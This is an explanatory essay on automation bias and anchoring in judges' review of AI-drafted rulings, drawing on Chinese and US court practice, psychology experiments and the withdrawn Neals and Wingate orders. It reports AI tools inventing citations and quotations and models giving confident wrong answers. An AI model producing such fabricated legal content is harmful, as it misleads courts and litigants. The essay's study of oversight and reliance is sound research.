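# Automation Bias and Anchoring in Judges' Review of AI-Generated Drafts

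## AI drafts in court and the two biases at issue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Anchoring is the tendency of a starting value or proposal to pull later judgments toward it, even when it is uninformative. Psychologists studied automation bias mostly in aircraft cockpits and anchoring in laboratory estimation tasks. Both now bear on courts because some judges work from AI drafts. An AI draft is all or part of a ruling that a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes in response to requests) produces for a judge to review and sign. Courts that allow such drafts almost always add that the judge must review the text and make the decision. In September 2025, Liu Guixiang, a judge of China's Supreme People's Court, stated this rule in its usual form, saying that AI only assists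 judges and that final decisions must rest with humans (Yoo, 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*).

CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, described how one judge, Zhao Yating, worked under that rule. The questions in her civil property case included whether a management company had met its duty of safety protection. An AI assistant sorted the litigation files, summarized the elements of the case and identified the key legal questions. After the hearing, one click gave Zhao more than 70 percent of a draft judgment. She said that the language and style still needed human work, but that "the reasoning and outcome are highly satisfactory."

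Her remark covers both the outcome and the reasoning, so the draft seems to have contained a result. It is unclear from the remark whether Zhao had reached her own result before she clicked, and that matters a good deal.

### What the judge has decided when the draft arrives

Some courts use software that recommends outcomes to judges. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, describes China's Same Type Case Reference system. A judge uploads a complaint or a hearing record, and the software retrieves similar past cases. It can also suggest a result, calculate an expected sentence and generate a draft judgment. According to *JudgeGPT*, FaXin, a language model that the Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024, issues an alert for supervisory review whenever a judge's decision differs from the AI recommendation, and the record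 of each action counts in the judge's performance review. These measures give judges a reason not to override the AI, that is, to depart from its recommendation. An older, related tool in American criminal courts is the risk score, which gives the judge a statistical estimate of the chance that a defendant will reoffend or miss court.

An AI system can also write reasons before the judge has decided, even if nobody asked it for a recommendation. The judge requests an analysis or a first draft of the ruling and reads a worked-out case for one side before forming a view. Unlike a risk score, the result comes with an argument in the style of a finished judgment. Several Chinese courts have drafting systems that could work this way. The Asia Business Daily, in *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings*, reported that the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court had piloted AI-drafted rulings in disputes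 over financial loans, labor and housing leases. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that a drafting system at the Hainan High People's Court cut the time to produce judgments by half. The time saving doesn't show whether judges decide before or after reading the draft, which is the difference between this practice and the next.

In the remaining situation, the AI writes up a decision the judge has already made. In areas of law he knows well, Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, settles on his judgment and then sometimes has AI draft the ruling. In *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, a Washington Post report, Wu found that Samantha Jessner of the Los Angeles County Superior Court and Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit court, do the same. All three said that they do not rely on AI to decide how they will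 rule, and that the draft gives them a starting point to edit, much like the templates that judges and clerks already use for routine orders. In a stricter form of this practice, here called deciding first, the judge records a conclusion before seeing any AI draft. Without that record, no one else can check later whether the draft changed the judge's conclusion.

Even judges who decide before they ask for a draft may have read a lot of machine output by then. Rodriguez feeds the filings into an AI tool before a hearing to get a timeline and the parties' claims, and he might ask it to identify weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. He says that he does his own preparation and treats the tool as "an extra set of eyes." Patterson told Wu that when his court asks its tool to analyze the law on a set of pleadings, the output states whether a claim rests on good law. That is close to a proposed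 outcome on the legal question, and it arrives well before the judge "decides." The three situations are therefore better understood as moments in a case than as types of court or judge, since one judge can pass through all of them in an afternoon.

### How common AI drafts are

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a Northwestern University survey co-written by Judge Rodriguez, is the most careful count so far. In December 2025, the researchers emailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges in the United States, and 112 (22.3 percent) responded. Just over 60 percent of the respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily, and 38.4 percent had never used any of the listed tools. Drafting rulings was among the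 least common uses they reported.

| Use of AI in the judge's own work | Share of judges | Judges (of 110 who answered) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% | 33 |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% | 17 |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases (letters, emails, articles) | 7.3% | 8 |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% | 5 |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% | 3 |
| Drafting documents filed in cases (orders, opinions, jury instructions) | 1.8% | 2 |
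| Making decisions | 1.8% | 2 |

*Shares from Jaitley and colleagues; the head counts follow from the shares by arithmetic.*

The bottom rows correspond roughly to the situations above, and they rest on a handful of people. With two judges out of 110, the true rate could be from a fraction of one percent to about six percent, before accounting for who chose to reply. According to LawNext, a legal technology news site, the researchers also acknowledge that judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply, and that some may have shaded their answers to suit what they thought others would approve of. The questionnaire had no question about whether the two judges who draft filed documents with AI had made up their minds beforehand.

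The survey may also undercount AI use. Fifteen judges who had reported using some AI tool also ticked "I don't use AI in my work." Judges reported somewhat more AI use by others in their chambers than by themselves, and Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to underestimate their staff's use than to overestimate it. One respondent wrote "I don't know." A judge can receive an AI draft without knowing it. In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued documents with false quotations and citations to nonexistent cases, which they attributed to a clerk and an intern using AI.

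The survey left out state courts, where most American litigation takes place, and adoption may be moving faster there. The start-up Learned Hand says that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court use its AI tool for judges, and the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a one-year pilot in March 2026 for certain civil motions. Federal practice has probably changed since December 2025 as well. In March, Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) described federal judges exploring AI for jury instructions and the procedural histories that open a ruling. A judge might well not think of this work as "drafting," even though the text is part of a filed document.

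Courts in Shenzhen, the technology center in southern China, routinely use a language model for drafting. Their 1,173 judges handle over 700,000 cases a year, and the AI system cut document preparation from an hour to under five minutes, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) reports that the system covers almost all civil and commercial cases. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) gives the newest figures, which come from the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court. Each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and dozens more Chinese cities are to receive the system. The accounts that repeat these figures cite no outside audit, and the court has an obvious interest in a good result. If the figures are accurate,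 each judge handled about three cases per working day.

Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied the Shenzhen system and found a regular sequence in which the judge makes an initial decision, the language model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. They expect this pattern to last however good the technology becomes, because the judge remains accountable for the ruling. If they are right, the largest known deployment of AI drafts is mostly an example of the write-up situation. They warn that a model that supplies reasons for the judge's initial decision may reinforce the judge's prior beliefs and so amplify errors and biases, although their own experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence for this.

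### Automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the standard demonstration of automation bias, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, in 1999. They distinguished omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, from commission errors, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice despite available contrary evidence.

In the experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. Meanwhile, they had to watch a set of gauges and a map, and press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters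 told this group that the aid could give faulty information or miss events, and that the other instruments were always accurate.

The aid failed by design on 12 of the 100 events. On six of them it gave no prompt when something happened, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students who had only their instruments. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports these rates as 41 percent and 3 percent. On the other six, the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, and students made the commission error of following it 3.92 times out of six on average, or 65 percent. Only one student made no commission errors, and almost a quarter made all six.

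Two of the less famous results matter just as much for courts. The students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the others, because the aid was right most of the time. An accurate aid can therefore raise average performance and still cause a new kind of error in the cases where it fails. The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that its directives were correct about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. They still made errors by following it, which is reason to doubt that a general awareness of AI's faults offers much protection.

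Unlike the students in the experiment, who had a demanding manual task and ten seconds to respond to a gauge, a judge has a written record and, in principle, time to read it. Skitka's instruments also gave a clear right answer, which a disputed contract seldom does. The 65 percent rate of following the aid's bad advice has no comparison group, since students without an aid received no such advice. The omission result is stronger evidence because both groups faced identical events.

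Skitka considers two explanations for commission errors. People may act on the machine's prompt without looking any further, or they may see the contrary evidence and discount it. A judge could likewise never open the exhibit that contradicts the draft, or could read the exhibit and still prefer the draft's version of it. Skitka and her colleagues pointed to three reasons for this behavior: people prefer the least effort, they work less hard when others share a task, and many of them see computers as authorities.

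### Anchoring

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of each participant, having rigged it to stop at 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for the participant's own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65, although the number on the wheel had no bearing on the answer. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

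People can also anchor on a starting point they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median answers were 2,250 and 512, respectively, and the correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward by far too little. Tversky and Kahneman thought anchoring generally happens because people start from an initial value and don't adjust enough. Later researchers ran anchoring experiments on sitting judges.

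### How one draft can set off both

Automation bias and anchoring have different sources, and either can occur without the other. Automation bias depends on how a person regards the machine, whether as more accurate or more diligent than they are, or at least as someone else's responsibility. Anchoring depends on where a person's thinking starts, and even a number from a wheel can set that starting point. An omission error may involve no anchor, because the problem is what the machine left out. The participants who watched the wheel were anchored by its number even though they had no reason to think it was related to the United Nations.

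An AI draft can trigger automation bias and anchoring in the same case. Suppose a tenant sues a landlord over repairs, and the draft awards $9,000. The draft leaves out the landlord's defense that the tenant refused to let the plumber in, and the judge, reviewing the draft paragraph by paragraph, misses this. That is an omission error. The draft also misdates the tenant's first complaint, and the judge accepts the date even though the letter is in the file, which is a commission error. Finally, the judge finds $9,000 a little high and awards $8,000, when without the draft she would have awarded $5,000. Anchoring has raised the award by $3,000, even though she used her own judgment to adjust the draft's figure.

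If the judge had recorded $5,000 before asking for the draft, the AI could not have supplied her starting figure. She could still have missed the omitted defense and the wrong date, because those errors were in the part of the ruling she left to the AI. Deciding first therefore protects better against anchoring on the result than against automation bias in the reasons. It is one form of cognitive forcing, which uses interface or workflow steps to make a person think before accepting advice.

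Researchers also detect the two biases in different ways. To measure automation bias, they need to know that the machine was wrong, which is easy to establish for a gauge reading or an invented citation but hard for a discretionary award. They can measure anchoring without a correct answer by showing different starting points to comparable groups and checking whether the groups' answers diverge. People can disagree about whether $8,000 was too much for the tenant, but if judges who saw a $9,000 draft award more on average than comparable judges who saw a $3,000 draft of the same case, the draft influenced the result.

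In research on machine advice, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice on a matter the person would have got right alone. It is narrower than a commission error because it excludes cases where the judge would have made the same mistake unaided. To establish over-reliance, a researcher needs either the answer the judge gave before seeing the advice or a comparison group that worked without the machine. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject machine advice that is better than one's own judgment. A judge who distrusts every AI draft on principle may leave errors in rulings that the draft would have corrected. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so a low override rate proves little by itself. A judge who signs 95 of 100 drafts unchanged may have caught the only five that were wrong, or may be signing drafts without checking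 them.

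## The case that review becomes a formality

A judge can review every AI draft and still leave the real decision to the software. People who hold this view don't need to assume that the judge is lazy. They expect an ordinary judge with an ordinary caseload to end up signing what the software wrote, for these reasons:

1. The draft settles which issues the ruling deals with and how it frames them.
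2. The judge reviews what is on the page, so she is unlikely to notice an issue or argument that the draft leaves out.
3. The prose reads well, and she takes that as a sign that the reasoning is sound.
4. Checking everything would take about as long as doing the work herself, so the time she saves comes from not checking.
5. She signs, and responsibility for any error falls on her, although she had no real chance to catch it.

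Some writers also worry that judges who all use the same model will drift in the same direction. Much of this literature is about lawyers or government algorithms in general, so each step of the argument needs some adjustment before it applies to judges.

### How a draft sets the terms

In October 2026 the Norwegian Bar Association responded to draft guidance from the Norwegian Courts Administration that would let judges use AI to draft summaries of the facts, improve language, check consistency and build templates from earlier cases. Gräsberg (2026), in *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI*, reports that the association warned of automation bias. The association wrote that "a well-written and seemingly balanced AI draft can set the premises" for the analysis that follows, even if the judge only meant to use AI as a tool.

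The association wants courts to keep AI out of weighing evidence, applying the law and giving reasons. It might accept AI for language, structure or proofreading once the judge has finished writing the text herself. This is stricter than requiring the judge to decide first, because a judge who records her conclusion and then has a model write the reasons from the case file would still break the association's rule. Gräsberg's report mentions no study supporting the warning.

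Martin (2026), who runs the legal AI company LawDroid, describes the same problem among lawyers in *When AI quietly hijacks legal judgment* and calls it the First Draft Trap. He argues that someone who starts from an AI draft has already accepted its direction, framing and legal theory, and that the editing that follows, "no matter how rigorous, is not the same as thinking." A senior partner reading a junior lawyer's memo is valuable, he says, because she sees what the memo doesn't address. He thinks a lawyer who always begins with a generated draft loses this ability.

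The tenant's repair case shows why omissions are hard to see. Every sentence about the landlord in that draft could have been accurate even though his defense was missing, so a judge could check each one against the file and still miss the omission. To find it, she has to go through the landlord's filings and ask whether the ruling answers each point. That is roughly how she would have started if she were writing the ruling herself.

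Martin bases the claim about framing on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, where the anchor and the answer were both numbers. A legal theory could plausibly anchor a reader in the same way, but Martin cites no experiment that tests this.

### Why mistakes read well

A judge who supervises law clerks learns to treat bad writing as a warning, because a muddled paragraph often comes from a muddled argument. Language models remove this signal. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, explains that these systems can favor fluency over accuracy because they predict likely text, and that their persuasive, human-like output encourages professionals to rely on them too much. Gultekin-Várkonyi concludes that without effective scrutiny, the human oversight that European law requires may remain "largely formal."

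A study of Indian law gives some support for the claim that a model's confidence doesn't always match its accuracy. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that leading models performed with high confidence on established contract principles and older case law. They did badly on recent changes in legislation, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act, and their rate of high-confidence errors peaked at 31.7 percent. The study tested the models, so it doesn't show how many lawyers or judges would have believed the wrong answers.

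### What checking costs

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, has given the argument about time its best-known form. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that when lawyers use AI to work faster, their need to verify its output by hand grows correspondingly, so the net value is often negligible. The podcast Future Ready Lawyer gives his test as a subtraction:

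net value of AI = time saved − cost of verifying its work

He argues that the second term is large because the models are opaque and disconnected from reality, and because lawyers owe strict duties of honesty to their clients and the court. The Lawyer Mag's *Lawyers should weigh possible reputational cost of AI use* quotes another reason: "the more we trust AI, the more costly mistakes are to clients."

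A judge has at least as strong a duty to get the law and the facts right. If Yuvaraj's reasoning carries over, she can save a lot of time only by leaving much of the draft unverified. A court's report of large time savings would then imply that its judges check less.

That conclusion is too quick, because judges spend time writing as well as reading and thinking. A judge who has read the file and reached a result can have a model write it up, then check the draft against what she already knows. She keeps much of the time saved even after checking. A judge who has the model summarize the file saves reading time, but she loses that saving if she verifies the summary, because she has to read the file to do so. The paradox is therefore much stronger for the second judge.

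If a judge at the Shenzhen court works 2,000 hours a year, the rise from 495 to 744 cases in the court's own figures cut the time per case from about four hours to about two hours and 40 minutes. Faster document preparation would account for about 55 minutes of that roughly 80-minute drop. The remaining 25 could come from longer working days, cases that need several documents, or less reading. Judges saved the full 55 minutes only if they spent no extra time checking what the system wrote.

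Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on a Canadian legal website, objects that Yuvaraj has no new empirical evidence. It also argues that lawyers adopt AI for particular elements of a file, so a tool that is bad at legal research may still be worth having. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) accepts the paradox but similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, which need little verification, from core legal work, which needs a lot. For a judge, this suggests that AI can save time on the procedural history at the top of a ruling without much danger, but that the reasons need much more checking.

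To check only the parts of a draft where the tool tends to fail, a judge would need to know which parts those are. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that lawyers usually have no evidence about where a given tool fails on a given task. Past experience helps less than it seems to, because AI models change continuously, sometimes under the same version name. A lawyer's certification or a judge's signature shows that a review occurred, but whether the review was effective depends on failure rates that nobody has measured.

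Penalties could still keep people checking. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers do check AI-generated briefs, because sanctions, malpractice claims and lost reputation are worse than the effort of checking. Its evidence is that courts have sanctioned lawyers for fabricated citations and ordered them to certify their AI use. This shows that the penalties exist, but not how carefully lawyers read. The argument also fits judges less well. A lawyer's opponent looks for mistakes in her brief and the judge can punish her for them, whereas a party who finds a mistake in a ruling has to raise it with the judge who made it and who may still have the case.

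Weak evidence suggests that people check mainly after a bad experience. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* also surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had come across fabricated citations said they verified more often. These are self-reports, and the more diligent students may simply have found more fabrications.

### Responsibility without control

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found two flaws. First, on the available evidence, people can't perform the oversight that the policies expect of them. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty or controversial tools look legitimate without fixing them. They create a false sense of security and let the agencies and vendors behind a tool shift the blame for its errors onto the people who operate it.

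Green cites *State v. Loomis* (2016) as an example. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, partly because they were free to disregard it. Green argues that this freedom helped to justify the tool although nobody had shown that judges could tell when the score was wrong. A rule that judges must review every AI draft could likewise help to justify using language models without evidence that judges can catch their errors. Green would instead require an agency to produce evidence that human oversight works before it adopts a tool.

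He also doubts that overseers have enough time. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes him saying they are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a related mistake by lawmakers, which they call the MABA-MABA trap after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at." Lawmakers see that an algorithm is rigid and a person is flexible, so they add a person and expect the best of both. But the combination has problems of its own. People rubber-stamp the algorithm's advice, defer to it too much, or depart from it in biased ways, and their own skills fade. It is also odd to rely on people to supervise a system built to outperform them.

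The three law professors ask what the human reviewer is there to do. They don't oppose human review, and they take no common position on whether people or algorithms should decide. If that person's role is to be accountable, she needs the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A judge with an AI draft has the power and presumably the judgment. But she may lack the information if she knows the case mainly through the draft, and she may lack the time if the court has raised her caseload because drafting is now faster.

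M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, call a person without these things a "liability sponge," someone who takes the blame for an outcome she couldn't control while the people who chose, bought or designed the system avoid it. For a judge, the blame would mostly mean reversal and embarrassment, since American judges are immune from damages suits over their rulings.

The judge's presence may also make a ruling look more legitimate, even if the reasons she gives are inaccurate. Crootof and colleagues point to a 2021 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, which found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. The effect of AI involvement was modest compared with that of whether someone had gathered the data specifically for the decision.

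Both works predate the use of ChatGPT in courts, and their evidence mostly concerns scores and other automated recommendations. An AI draft also includes reasons, which a judge can check against the file and the law. Those reasons could make her review more effective than a review of a bare number, but they could also make the draft more persuasive when it is wrong.

### One model and many judges

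Some judges award more than others for the same injury, but many of these differences cancel out across a whole court. If every judge starts from the same model's drafts, the model's leaning doesn't cancel out.

Suppose that a judge's final award is a weighted average of the draft's figure and the figure she would have reached alone:

award = w × draft + (1 − w) × own figure

In the tenant's case the draft's figure was $9,000, the judge alone would have awarded $5,000, and she awarded $8,000, so the draft's weight, w, was 0.75. Suppose a group of judges reviewed the same case and draft, and their own figures ran from $3,000 to $7,000 and averaged $5,000. If they gave the draft the same weight, their awards would run from $7,500 to $8,500 and average $8,000. The draft would shrink the range from $4,000 to $1,000 and raise the average award by $3,000. A court that monitored only how much its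 judges disagreed would record this as an improvement.

The argument depends on models tending to decide cases differently from judges, and *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) provides some evidence that they do. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since replaced, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetically the case materials portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried without success to prompt the model to behave more like the judges.

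Some readers will prefer the model's approach, and law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Whichever approach is better, a whole bench that used such a model could drift toward precedent without anyone having chosen this. But the 31 judges never saw GPT-4o's answers, so the experiment can't show that a judge who read the model's draft would move toward it. It shows only that the judges and one model leaned differently on one case.

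Weaker evidence suggests that newer models may share some leanings too. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), a small study by a high school student, ran legal and moral scenarios ten times each on five models from 2025. All five set higher compensation in a discrimination case when the employer was prestigious, by a factor of about 1.6 to 3, compared with 3 among people in earlier research. But one model's awards ranged from $8 million to $35 million and another's from $20 million to $325 million. If drafts vary that much, two judges who use the same model could start from very different anchors, and the uniform pull would be weaker than the formula suggests.

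Models could also lead a court to favor older law. Crootof argued in 2019 that translating judicial decision-making into code could make it harder for the law to evolve. The Indian result fits this concern, since the models did worst where the legislature had recently changed the rules.

### Rulings that went out unchecked

The best-documented failures are two orders that American federal judges withdrew in 2025. On June 30, Julien Neals in New Jersey declined to dismiss a securities class action over CorMedix, a drug company. By July 22, the defendants' lawyers had found that his opinion attributed quotes to the defendants that they denied making, credited court decisions with quotations they don't contain, and misstated the outcomes of cited cases. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, described these errors in a letter to Neals. Neals answered that a law school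 intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without authorization, and said the opinion was released because of "human error."

Henry Wingate issued the other order in Mississippi on July 20, temporarily blocking a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools. Wingate (2025) explained in a letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesize public information on the docket. His chambers normally put each draft through several levels of review, including cite-checking tools, but they posted an early draft of this order that had skipped the process. Wingate blamed "a lapse in human oversight." He replaced the order on July 23, after the defendants asked for a correction. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law and references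 to people who did not appear in the case among the errors in the two orders.

In March 2026 came reports of a Quebec judgment that also cited invented cases.

The two American cases are good evidence that requiring review doesn't guarantee it. Wingate's chambers had a checking procedure, and an order got past it. In both cases the parties found the errors, although Gultekin-Várkonyi credits Neals with detecting them himself. Wingate's remedy also illustrates Yuvaraj's argument about cost, since a second clerk now reviews every draft independently and staff print each cited case and attach it to the final version. Neals banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders.

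The cases are much weaker evidence of anchoring. Wingate wrote that the order missed its review, and he doesn't say in his letter whether he read it before it went out, so he may not have been anchored by it. The outcomes don't settle the question either. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals filed a corrected opinion in late August and again declined to dismiss the suit. Wingate wrote that the errors lay in unconfirmed information and didn't affect his core legal reasoning or his judgment on the merits. The AI text may not have influenced either outcome. But a judge anchored by the first version would probably reach the same result in the second, and no one has a ruling that either chambers wrote on the same motion without AI.

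Fabrications are the errors most likely to come to light, because opposing counsel can look up a quotation and prove that it is false. Counsel can't look up whether a judge adopted a draft's framing of the dispute. Most withdrawn orders would therefore involve fabrications whether anchoring was common or rare.

Both judges accepted that their chambers had made mistakes but, contrary to the "liability sponge" idea, traced the errors to an intern and a clerk. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Senator Grassley complained that some judges seemed to think accountability "runs only one way." He noted that in a case assigned to one of the two judges, a magistrate judge had publicly chastised a lawyer for using AI in a brief.

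### Which steps have evidence

| Step | Closest evidence | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| The draft fixes issues and framing | Anchoring experiments with numbers | That a written legal argument anchors a judge in the same way |
| Omissions stay invisible | Skitka's students missed far more events when their aid gave no prompt | That judges, who have more time and both sides' filings, miss them too |
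| Fluent prose passes for sound reasoning | High-confidence errors in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* | That judges believe such errors because of the prose |
| Saved time comes from not checking | The orders that Neals and Wingate withdrew show that chambers sometimes skip checks | How often this happens, and how much of the saving it explains |
| The signer had no real chance to catch the error | Green's review of research on human oversight | That the research applies to drafts that come with reasons |
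| One model pulls many judges the same way | Posner and Saran on GPT-4o's different leanings | That judges adopt the leaning from a draft |

Review can fail even if only part of this chain holds. If a judge never checks the citations, fabricated ones get through even when the draft doesn't influence her view of the case. Another judge could verify every citation and still award the tenant $3,000 too much.

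## The case that the judge still decides

Many judges and court officials who work with AI drafts disagree with this account. They point out that judges have always worked from text other people wrote, including the parties' briefs and memos from their own staff. A judge reads such text critically, makes up her mind and signs the result. In their view, an AI draft is one more text to read, and the time it saves goes into work only a judge can do.

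The argument became public in California in April 2026, after the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing the drafting tool made by the start-up Learned Hand. Arthur Gilbert, a retired appeals court justice, attacked the idea in a newspaper column, *'The horror! The horror!'* (2026). The column included two paragraphs against AI that Gilbert had asked ChatGPT to write in his style, and he admitted they were "not bad." Riff (2026), who supervises the court's civil division, replied for the court in *No 'Horror' here*. He denied that judges were in thrall to "a digital oracle," a phrase he attributed to Gilbert but that came from one of ChatGPT's paragraphs.

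McCormack (2026), a former chief justice of Michigan, gave the fullest reply in *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*. She pointed out that law clerks have drafted rulings for over a century without anyone calling it an abdication. Gilbert (2026), in *The horror of misunderstanding*, then granted that AI is useful but still worried that courts would rely on it too much.

### Courts as they are

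McCormack compares the AI draft with what litigants get now. Her examples include a single mother whose summary judgment motion (a request to decide a case without a trial) has sat in a pile for 14 months, and a defendant whose motion against his conviction has waited two years because nobody has had time to read it. She adds that 40 percent of judicial officers report chronic fatigue and a third cannot sleep. A judge who checks a decent draft could easily do better than a tired judge who skims the motion a year late.

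According to a press release from Learned Hand, the Los Angeles court has nearly 600 judicial officers and receives about 1.2 million cases a year. That is about 2,000 cases per officer, or one for every working hour. Many are presumably traffic tickets and other small matters that take minutes, but the hard motions have to fit into the remaining time. In *Not if, but when* (2026), a Daily Journal podcast interview, Riff blamed the wait between filing a motion and getting it heard on the limited capacity of research attorneys, the staff lawyers who help judges prepare.

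McCormack's figures measure delay and distress, though, and are little evidence of how carefully judges read once they reach a case. A court with no time to read the motion may also have no time to check the draft ruling on it. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (2026), Jeffrey Ehrlich, a California appellate lawyer who favors AI drafts, raises the same concern about judges and clerks too busy to draft rulings. He wants courts to build verification into their workflows, because the pressure that leads them to adopt AI can also leave them too little time to check its drafts.

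Checking usually takes less time than writing, so the answer to Ehrlich's question can be yes if the court lets judges keep the time they save. But they may not get to keep it. McCormack cites Jevons' paradox, the observation that people burned more coal once steam engines used it more efficiently, to argue that AI won't put judges out of work. By the same reasoning, if faster rulings attract more filings, the saved hours go to the extra cases, and each case gets no more attention than before. In Shenzhen, cases per judge rose by half in a year, according to the court's own figures.

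Kralik (2026), a retired Los Angeles judge, argues in *Keep humans on the bench* that policy choices created the workload, so the people who made those choices should pay for at least 100 more judges and justices. Hiring them would change the comparison and may be the better policy. But judges who haven't been hired can't help the woman whose motion has waited 14 months, so McCormack's comparison is the relevant one for a court choosing what to do this year. It supports the claim that an AI draft could bring litigants a better ruling sooner, which is narrower than the claim that judges still decide, because it could be true even if the judge did little more than sign the draft.

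### What Los Angeles is testing

The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026) reports that half a dozen civil judges got access to an AI tool in February 2026, under a contract of a little over $300,000 that runs into early 2027. The tool summarizes motions and can draft a tentative ruling, the provisional decision that California judges often issue before a hearing, using samples of the judge's writing style. Judges must review and edit a draft before they adopt it.

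It is hard to establish whether any of these drafts has become a ruling. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, an investigation by the news site CalMatters, reports that David Slayton, the court's executive officer, said the six judges and their research attorneys mainly used the tool for research, summaries and help with tentative rulings. A court spokesperson said that testing covered only motions that judges had already decided, although the contract allows live cases. In the Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026), Riff said it was "not true" that judges were using generative AI to draft orders. These statements are consistent if the judges are making practice drafts on old motions. But Samantha Jessner, one of the testers, told Wu that she uses AI to help draft rulings once she has decided, which is harder to reconcile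 with the other statements.

Practice drafts on old motions can show how often the tool agrees with a judge who worked without it, but not how a judge would rule after reading the draft. To find that out, the court would have to give the same undecided motion to two groups of judges and show the draft to only one group. The court says it evaluates the tool by the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research and sound analysis. Those standards cover the draft's quality but not its effect on the judge.

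Learned Hand's assurances have a similar gap. Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, says that its Deep Verify process examines every sentence of a draft and that links let the judge check the sources herself. These are a vendor's claims, and LAist reports that the company has published no results from its tests for bias and accuracy. Even if Deep Verify works as Klapper describes, it covers only the sentences in the draft, so it could not catch the omission of the landlord's defense in the tenant's case.

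### Whether judges' distrust carries over

Defenders of AI drafts expect judges to be as skeptical of the drafts as they are of the persuasive arguments they read throughout their careers. Rodriguez (2025), in *Judging AI*, points out that lawyers were inventing cases long before AI and that a careless judge could always copy the winning side's brief. He finds it ironic that a legal system that trusts judges with life-or-death decisions might not trust them to choose their tools. Even Kralik, who opposes the Los Angeles pilot, showed healthy distrust when he discarded some research attorneys' work because he "didn't need a third bad brief" to help him with the other two.

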